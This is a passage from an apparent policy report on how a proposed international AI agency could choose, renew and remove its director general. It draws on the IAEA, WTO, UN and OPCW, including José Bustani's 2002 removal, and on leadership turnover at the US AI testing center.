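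Abstentions change these results if the agency counts only votes cast, as the IAEA does. The smaller bloc can then block a candidate under a two-thirds rule only if all 12 of its members vote against. If one abstains, the larger bloc's candidate can win by 23 to 11. Three of the larger bloc's 14 members could abstain, and the other 11 could still block a candidate with 21 votes.

If the rule is a simple majority of votes cast, the nine unaligned members might all abstain to avoid taking sides. Their abstention would still decide the result, because the larger bloc would then win by 14 votes to 12.

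### Extra votes for computing power or money

Governments that have most of the computing power or pay most of the budget will probably ask for more votes. The IEA's formula, which gives each member three votes plus a share of 100 more, illustrates the effect. Suppose the smaller bloc has 70% of the members' computing power and pays 30% of the budget, the larger bloc has 20% and pays 60%, and the unaligned members have 10% and pay 10%.

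| Basis for votes | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Unaligned | Needed at two-thirds | Blocs that can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 14 | 12 | 9 | 24 | Both |
| Three each, plus computing power | 62 | 106 | 37 | 137 | The smaller |
| Three each, plus budget share | 102 | 66 | 37 | 137 | The larger |

If the extra votes depend on computing power, the smaller bloc and the unaligned members together have 143 of the 205 votes, which is more than two-thirds and enough to appoint a director general whom all 14 members of the larger bloc oppose. If only a simple majority of 103 is required, the smaller bloc can make the appointment alone. If the extra votes depend on the budget, the larger bloc is one vote short of a simple majority and can reach two-thirds with the unaligned members' help. Each bloc will therefore prefer the measure on which it leads.

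The IEA also requires the support of at least half of the members voting, which makes it harder for a few governments with many votes to decide the outcome. With that requirement, the smaller bloc's 106 votes would not be enough, because its 12 governments would need the support of six more.

Computing power is also hard to count. A company based in one country may own chips in another, and both governments could claim them. Governments would want to report a high figure when the agency allocates votes and a low one when it conducts inspections, so using the same declaration for both might keep them fairly honest. Payments are easier to verify, but a new agency has no payment history, and a government could promise a large contribution to gain votes and then fail to pay. Founders could instead base votes on money the agency has already received.

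### The World Trade Organization and consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) chooses its director-general by consensus, which means a candidate wins if no member present formally objects. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have never chosen a director-general that way.

In 1999 the members of the World Trade Organization deadlocked over two candidates to succeed Renato Ruggiero of Italy as director-general. The United States backed Mike Moore, a former prime minister of New Zealand, while Japan and much of Southeast Asia backed Supachai Panitchpakdi, Thailand's deputy prime minister. Neither side gave way, and Ruggiero left at the end of April without a successor. In July the members agreed that Moore would serve for three years from September 1999 and Supachai for the three years after that.

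The post had been empty for four months when Moore started. He then had three months to prepare for a conference of trade ministers in Seattle, which was supposed to launch a new round of talks but failed to do so. Governments disagreed about so much that an earlier appointment probably would not have saved it.

In December 2002 the WTO's members adopted a written procedure to avoid a repeat. It starts nine months before the director-general's term ends. Governments have one month to nominate candidates, who then have three months to make themselves known. For the next two months, the chair of the WTO's General Council and two colleagues ask each government privately whom it prefers. They consider how many governments support each candidate and how widely that support is spread across regions and levels of development. The weakest candidates are expected to withdraw after each round of consultations.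 Members can vote as a last resort.

The procedure had its hardest test in 2020, when Roberto Azevêdo of Brazil left a year early and eight people ran to replace him. Consultations cut the field to five, then to two. On 28 October the chair, David Walker of New Zealand, reported that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former Nigerian finance minister, had the most support and the best chance of consensus. The United States objected. It preferred the other finalist, South Korean trade minister Yoo Myung-hee, and argued that the WTO needed someone with more trade experience.

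The other members could have forced a vote and would almost certainly have won it. They waited instead, perhaps because they did not want a director-general whom the world's largest economy had formally rejected. Joe Biden won the American presidential election in November. On 5 February 2021 Yoo withdrew and Biden's administration announced its support for Okonjo-Iweala. The members appointed her ten days later, and she took office on 1 March, after the WTO had gone six months without a director-general.

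The 2002 procedure narrowed the field well, reducing eight candidates to one in about two months. But when a large member rejected the remaining candidate, the procedure's only remedy was a vote that nobody wanted to call. A change of government in Washington ended the deadlock, which is not something founders can provide for in a treaty.

### The United Nations and the veto

The UN gives five countries a formal veto over its choice of secretary-general. The 15-member Security Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly makes the appointment. A recommendation needs nine votes, with none against from the permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A permanent member that abstains does not block the candidate. The Council has never recommended more than one person at a time, according to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026),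 and the Assembly has always accepted its choice.

António Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The search for his successor started more than a year earlier with the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 2025 from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), sent jointly by the presidents of the Assembly and the Council. It invited each government to nominate one candidate, who should publish a vision statement and disclose who was paying for the campaign. Candidates could answer questions publicly in the Assembly before the Council began to choose. The letter set no deadline for nominations and let a government that withdrew its candidate nominate another.

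It also asked candidates with jobs in the UN system to "consider" suspending their work during the campaign. Rafael Grossi was still holding press conferences as head of the IAEA in November.

The Council tests support with straw polls, in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which show whether a candidate faces a veto but not who would cast it. The Council does not publish the results, but they leak quickly, as The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reported.

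Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who has led the UN's trade and development body, got ten encouragements in the first poll on 30 July. She got seven in August and nine in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). On 16 October the Council used red ballots for the first time in the contest. ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that none of the seven candidates had the backing of all five permanent members.

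Five days later Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, entered the race. The Council went back to identical ballots for the next poll, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), so nobody could tell from that round whether she faced a veto. Grossi came second in that poll with nine encouragements. According to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026), Grynspan reached 12 encouragements on 5 November but dropped to ten in the ninth poll, when at least two permanent members opposed each of the eight candidates.

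The Council held its tenth poll on 30 November, again with red ballots. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gave these results for the four leading candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
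| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan's 11 votes to four would have won under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. Because permanent members have a veto, Nusseibeh may be closer to winning even though she has three fewer supporters. If the one permanent member that opposes her decided to encourage her instead, she would have nine votes and no veto against her. Grynspan already has enough votes, but she needs two permanent members to stop opposing her. Hürriyet Daily News' *Intrigue ratchets up as UN struggles to pick its new leader* reported a widespread belief that those two are the United States and Russia, and that Nusseibeh is probably Washington's favourite. Nusseibeh also faces accusations that her country, the UAE, has armed or otherwise backed a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies.

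The Council still had no winner on 4 December. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that all 15 members wanted a decision before the end of the year but might have to make contingency plans.

AI is one of the subjects that divide the permanent members, according to ABC News, but there is no sign that a candidate's views on it have decided any votes. Grynspan argued in 2025 that developing countries should help write a global framework for AI, and Grossi has promoted nuclear power for data centres. The result will still matter for AI because the secretary-general recommends the members of the UN's scientific panel.

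The best defence of the veto is that it produces a leader the great powers will listen to. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank that works on preventing conflict, told Reuters that getting such a leader may mean accepting a messy process. But Guterres's tenure suggests that a great power's initial consent does not last ten years. No permanent member opposed him in the deciding poll of 2016, yet critics say he has since fallen out with both Washington and Moscow.

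A country with a veto can also use it to bargain for senior posts. In 1996 a permanent member of the UN Security Council, widely believed to be France, opposed Kofi Annan of Ghana for secretary-general in repeated polls, until all 15 members supported him in the eighth. Security Council Report describes a general understanding that France changed its position after it was promised a senior UN post. An AI agency that gave vetoes to the United States and China should expect them to seek senior posts in the same way, and head of inspections would be an obvious choice.

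### Ways out of a deadlock

Dropping the candidate with the fewest votes after each round, as the IAEA does, shortens a crowded contest. The UN Security Council relies on candidates to withdraw, and in 2016 only three of 13 did so while it was still polling. Koro Bessho, the Japanese ambassador who presided over the Council when that year's polls began, later suggested removing candidates with too few positive votes or too many negative ones, according to Sievers and Daws in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. The Council still has no such rule in 2026, and after the ninth poll the American ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside", according to Massoud (2026) in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*.

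Eliminating the candidate with the fewest votes can remove the most widely acceptable one. Suppose the unaligned members of the 35-seat board nominate a neutral candidate who is both blocs' second choice and acceptable to all 35 members. On the first ballot, the blocs' candidates get 14 and 12 votes and the neutral candidate gets nine. The neutral candidate is eliminated, and the blocs are left in a deadlock. A poll in which members give their view of each candidate separately, like the UN's, would reveal the neutral candidate's broad support. But members could still discourage candidates they would accept in order to help their favourite. If 12 negative votes were enough to disqualify a candidate, either bloc could remove every rival before formal voting began.

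Reopening nominations helped break a deadlock over the UN secretary-general in 1981. China was vetoing Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who wanted a third term, and the United States was vetoing Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After 16 failed ballots in three weeks, the Security Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside. He then asked the permanent members which of nine new candidates they would oppose, and all 15 members which ones they would encourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru emerged as broadly acceptable. The Council's straw polls grew out of Otunnu's improvised survey.

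In 1981, it helped that both front-runners stood down. When the IAEA reopened nominations in 2009, the losing candidates could return, and the same two people reached the final again. But if a rule barred losing candidates from returning, a bloc could nominate someone it doesn't care about, block its rival's best candidate until both are out, and then nominate the person it wanted all along. If late nominations are always possible, a strong candidate may also prefer to wait while the others damage one another. The founders of an AI agency could put late candidates through the same hearings and disclosures as everyone else, so that entering late would at least not spare them scrutiny.

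Splitting the term between two candidates, as the WTO did, lets both sides claim a win. But governments also learn that they can get half the term by holding out, so a bloc with a weak candidate has more reason to refuse to withdraw. At a new agency, the first half would be worth more because the first director general hires the first staff and shapes the post. The bloc whose candidate serves second also has to trust the others to keep their promise three years later, when the membership may have changed.

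An acting head keeps the organisation running during a deadlock, but governments may also disagree about who that should be. In 2020 the WTO's members were supposed to choose one of its four deputy directors-general as acting head, but they could not agree, so all four stayed on and shared the work. A government that likes the acting head also has less reason to settle the main contest.

1 for 8 Billion, a campaign for a more open process for selecting the UN secretary-general, proposes in *New report explains contingency for a Secretary-General leaving office early* that the deputy secretary-general should take over automatically while a full selection goes ahead. An automatic rule would prevent an argument over who serves in the interim, but governments would then fight harder over who becomes deputy.

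The acting head also needs real powers. When UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, his American assistant Andrew Cordier took charge informally, over Soviet objections. U Thant of Burma became acting secretary-general nearly seven weeks later. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) recounts that Cordier could not change the size, strategy or rules of engagement of the UN force in the Congo during that time. It warns that a deputy who simply took over in 2027 would have no legal basis for decisions that only a secretary-general can make. At an AI agency, such decisions might include opening an inspection or ordering a pause in training, so the treaty should specify whether an acting head can make them.

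Extending the incumbent's term is simpler, but a new agency has no incumbent, and even the UN may find it difficult. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years without a new recommendation from the Security Council. Sievers and Daws disagree with people who cite this as a precedent for the Assembly to act alone, because the Council's original recommendation had not mentioned the length of Lie's term, so the Assembly could claim it was still acting on that recommendation. The Council has specified the dates of every term since 1976.

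A fallback majority lowers the threshold after a set number of failed ballots. Suppose the 35-seat board requires 24 votes (two-thirds) in the first six ballots and 18 after that. Once the threshold falls, the larger bloc needs only four unaligned members, so it can wait out the first six ballots without offering anything. Everyone will know this from the start, and the two-thirds rule will only delay the result.

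Lowering the threshold to 21 would be harder to exploit. The larger bloc would then need seven of the nine unaligned members and the smaller bloc would need all nine, so neither could count on winning by waiting, and both might be more willing to accept a neutral candidate. The lower threshold should also apply automatically on a fixed date. In 2020 the WTO's members could have held a fallback vote, but only if someone requested it, and nobody did.

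## Setting the term, renewal and removal

How freely a director general reports on a powerful member depends partly on how that member can retaliate, such as by blocking a second term or organising a dismissal. The founders settle much of this in the treaty and the first director general's contract.

### Length and renewal

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, appoints its director general for four years and allows only one renewal. The IAEA and the IEA do not limit the number of renewals.

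Twelve of the IAEA Board's 35 members can block a director general's reappointment, so towards the end of a term, a director general who wants another has a reason not to anger any government that could persuade eleven others to vote with it. Even if that government makes no threat, an inspection report might come out three months late or in milder words, without outsiders ever learning why.

Past votes can't show how often this happens. The Soviet Union walked out over Sigvard Eklund's first appointment at the IAEA and then backed him for four more terms. The votes would look the same whether he did the job well or took care not to offend Moscow.

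If the treaty allows only one renewal, the director general does not have to win votes for reappointment during the second term. That protection comes late for a new agency, because the first term is when it publishes its first findings and decides how hard to press a government that refuses an inspection. With a single long term, the director general never has to seek reappointment, but members have to keep a poor choice for longer, and the director general will still want a job afterwards.

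| Term | What a powerful member can threaten | When members can choose again |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed term | Dismissal at any meeting | At any time |
| Two years, renewable | Refusal to renew, almost from the start | After two years |
| Four years, renewable without limit | Refusal to renew, in every term | Every four years |
| Four years, renewable once | Refusal to renew, in the first term only | After four years |
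| Seven years, not renewable | Removal, or trouble over the next job | After seven years |

Ulf Lantzke ran the IEA for more than nine years without a fixed term, although having none seems to leave a director in the weakest position. But he didn't have to send inspectors into his members' laboratories, so his example may not apply to the head of an AI agency that does.

### José Bustani at the OPCW

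José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director general in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the conference of member states reappointed him by acclamation until 12 May 2005. Bustani and the OPCW later disagreed about what that acclamation meant, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The OPCW maintained that some members already disliked his management and had accepted him only because nobody else was standing and they hoped he would improve. Bustani replied that members had praised his work and had a full year to find someone else.

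The early decision later caused problems. On 23 February 2001 the British ambassador and other large contributors visited Bustani to object to his cuts to the verification programme, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament. On the same day, Bustani and the conference's chair exchanged the letters that formalised his second term. In April Britain joined a similar visit to press him for better financial controls and a different budget for 2002. If members had waited until early 2001 to decide on a second term, these governments could have looked for another candidate, and members would not have had to dismiss Bustani.

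By early 2002 the United States, under a new government, wanted Bustani gone. On 28 February its representative asked him to resign, and six days later the State Department circulated a paper with 30 complaints, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The Americans accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget (Brugger 2002) and had reportedly threatened to stop paying.

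On 22 March the Executive Council voted on an American motion calling for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so it failed. A State Department spokesman argued that the vote still showed Bustani could no longer lead, and the United States asked for a special session of the full conference.

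The conference opened in The Hague on 21 April. Members had to spend 24 hours seeking a consensus before voting by roll call (OPCW, 2002). The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists 48 states in favour of removing Bustani, including Britain, Germany, India and Japan. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. Another 43 states, including France, abstained, and Bustani lost his post immediately.

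This time abstentions did not count. The conference needed two-thirds of the members voting for or against, and the difference between the two rules was decisive:

| Rule | Executive Council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for or against | 17 of 22: would have passed | 48 of 55: passed |
| Two-thirds of all members | 17 of 41: failed | 48 of 145: would have failed |

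The 48 governments made up a third of the OPCW's membership. To save Bustani, 18 of the 43 governments that abstained would have had to vote against his removal by roll call, in front of the American delegation. Some might have done so in a secret ballot.

The governments that removed him had a serious argument. According to Hansard, British ministers said he had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members and the organisation needed someone every member could trust. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the American delegate denied that the United States was bullying an independent official. The complaints of 2001 also suggest that nobody invented the worries about money to justify removing him.

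Bustani warned the members' foreign ministers that removing him would set a dangerous precedent. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. He later said this was the real reason for the campaign against him. Associated Press (2002) reported that Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had praised Bustani's leadership in a personal letter. Both explanations may be partly right, since a government can have genuine complaints about an official and act on them only when he obstructs its plans. No independent body examined the complaints before the vote.

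### What the tribunal could and could not do

Bustani took his case to the ILO's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. He argued that the convention let the conference appoint a director general but gave it no power to dismiss one. He asked for his lost pay and €1 million in moral damages, which he promised to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's authority and that a director general was not a staff member. It also argued that a loss of confidence justified dismissal because it endangered the whole organisation.

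The judges ruled for Bustani in July 2003. They found that members had called the special session correctly, but described the stated reasons for his dismissal as "extremely vague". In their view, a director general is an international civil servant, and letting members end the appointment at will would expose the post to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the director general had presented a defence to an independent and impartial body.

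The tribunal set the decision aside. It awarded Bustani €50,000 in moral damages, €5,000 in costs, and his pay up to May 2005, less anything the OPCW had already paid him for leaving.

The ruling protects a director general's contract and makes dismissal without a hearing expensive. It could not give Bustani back his authority. He had not asked for reinstatement, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already been in the post for almost a year. The judges did not need to decide whether the American complaints were true or what had motivated them.

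A director general who reads the judgment will therefore learn that defying a large contributor can still lead to dismissal, though with compensation. The contributor risks very little, because the OPCW had to pay the damages. If the United States covered its usual 22% of the €50,000, it paid €11,000. Brazil and the other states that had voted to keep Bustani would have paid their shares too.

*Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. This supports the OPCW's side of the argument, because an employment tribunal can compensate someone for losing a job but can't make governments work with a person they refuse to trust.

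### Writing a removal clause

Although the convention did not provide for dismissal, its members removed Bustani, improvising the grounds and the procedure. An AI agency's treaty should specify both before anyone takes office.

If a single member can start a removal, a government can do so in the week it hears about an unwelcome finding. The treaty could bar members under investigation from starting a removal, but a director general in trouble might then open investigations into critics to protect themselves. It would be safer to require that a quarter of the board, drawn from at least three regions, request the removal. The United States could probably have met that condition in 2002, but a government with fewer allies could not. Even a powerful government would have to win over others before it could put the director general's job in doubt.

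The grounds for removing a director general should be specific and ones that outsiders can check, such as hiding shares in an AI company, taking a bribe or becoming too ill to work. A loss of confidence doesn't meet this test, because a large contributor can create one by announcing it. A small panel of judges from outside the agency should establish the facts before the board votes.

Some founders will still want to be able to remove a leader who has done nothing wrong but whom few governments will deal with. They should put that power, and the compensation, in the contract. In a later case reported by the Third World Network, two former deputy heads of the World Trade Organization challenged the early end of their contracts, and the ILO's tribunal found that the staff rules permitted termination in the organisation's interest. The tribunal might be stricter about a director general, whose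 independence matters more. The contract should also name the court that will hear disputes. UNESCO added such a clause for its head in 1999, while the OPCW spent much of its defence arguing that Bustani had brought his case to the wrong tribunal.

The majority required for removal matters most to a director general who is deciding whether to publish something that might anger a member. If removal takes two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, an angry member of a 35-seat board can win with 12 votes when six governments oppose the removal and 17 abstain. If it takes two-thirds of all members, the angry member needs 24 votes, including its own, however many abstain. The stricter rule will also protect some bad directors general, which is a reason not to make the term too long.

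### Running for another office

A removal clause does not address a director general's ambitions for another office. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, discussed his candidacy for UN secretary-general with reporters on 29 October 2025, after presenting the agency's annual report in New York, according to the United Nations' *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser*. Argentina nominated him the following month.

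The UN asked candidates for secretary-general who worked in its system to consider suspending their work. PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan stepped aside from the UN's trade and development body. Grossi stayed at the IAEA. He told PassBlue that the UN required candidates only to consider suspending their work, and that he had "seriously considered the matter". He said that his responsibilities meant he had to continue, and that he had informed the IAEA's Board. According to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), he did not answer a further email asking how he would keep the campaign's funding separate from his official work.

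Grossi has a conflict of interest because all five governments that can veto his candidacy have strong views about what the IAEA should say about Iran. Iran opposed his candidacy in December 2025 and accused him of failing to uphold international law, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (2025). An inspector who does the job properly will annoy the governments he inspects, so Iran's opposition is poor evidence of bias. But the campaign gives Iran another reason to dismiss whatever he reports.

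There is no public evidence that Grossi has softened or sharpened a finding to win votes. If he was trying to please the permanent members, it hasn't worked. He was second in the poll of 20 November, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026), but fell to fourth ten days later.

His defence also has some force. The campaign has lasted more than a year, over a quarter of an IAEA term, and during that time the agency has been trying to get its inspectors back into Iranian sites bombed in June 2025. If Grossi had taken leave, an acting head would have had to negotiate. A rule that sends a campaigning director general on leave therefore protects the agency's impartiality but leaves it without its leader during the campaign.

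An AI agency could go further and have the director general promise not to seek another international post before the term ends. The promise would deter some ambitious people, and a director general determined to run for another post could still resign first. It would be most useful with a single-term limit, because a director general who cannot serve again will start thinking about the next job sooner.

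### The turnover at the American testing center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. Its director has no protected term. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration had pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a more polite account, in which an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had changed its plans.

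Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That may be true, but the department expected to name a new director within weeks, and Raman was still filling in as director in November.

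By then the center had a new name and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worried that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

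The turnover did not necessarily cause the silence, and a national testing body is supposed to work for its government. Still, to remove Bustani from the OPCW, the United States had to publish its complaints and, after losing one vote, win another with the votes of 47 other governments. CAISI, by contrast, lost two directors in about three months, and the public has only unnamed officials' accounts of why.

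### A long single term or an early review

AI changes so fast that a long first term is risky. If founders had appointed someone for seven years in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, that person would be in office until the end of 2029. A shorter term would also give governments that joined after the founding an earlier say in who leads the agency. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director general, served only two years, so its members chose a successor early.

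But a short term means the next contest for the job starts sooner. The IAEA starts looking for a director general about 15 months before a term ends. On that timetable, someone with a two-year term would have nine months before the board began to consider reappointment, and would spend much of that time hiring. The agency could easily make its first serious finding against a powerful member during the board's review.

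Replacing the director general may not help the agency keep up with a fast-moving technology. If models become too advanced for the agency's tests or legal powers, a successor will inherit the same tests and powers. The board can review those every year without putting anyone's job at risk.

An early review is less dangerous for the director general if the contract extends automatically unless the board votes to end it. Suppose the contract runs for two years and then extends to six, with no further renewal, unless 24 of the board's 35 members vote to stop it. A hostile government would need 23 allies to end the director general's tenure, and every abstention would help the director general. If reappointment instead required 24 votes in favor, the government would need only 11 allies.

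However, this arrangement would also protect a director general who was merely bad at the job. Sterling Cole had lost most of his support at the IAEA by the end of his term, but he might well have survived a review after two years, because the United States would have needed only about a third of the Board to keep him.
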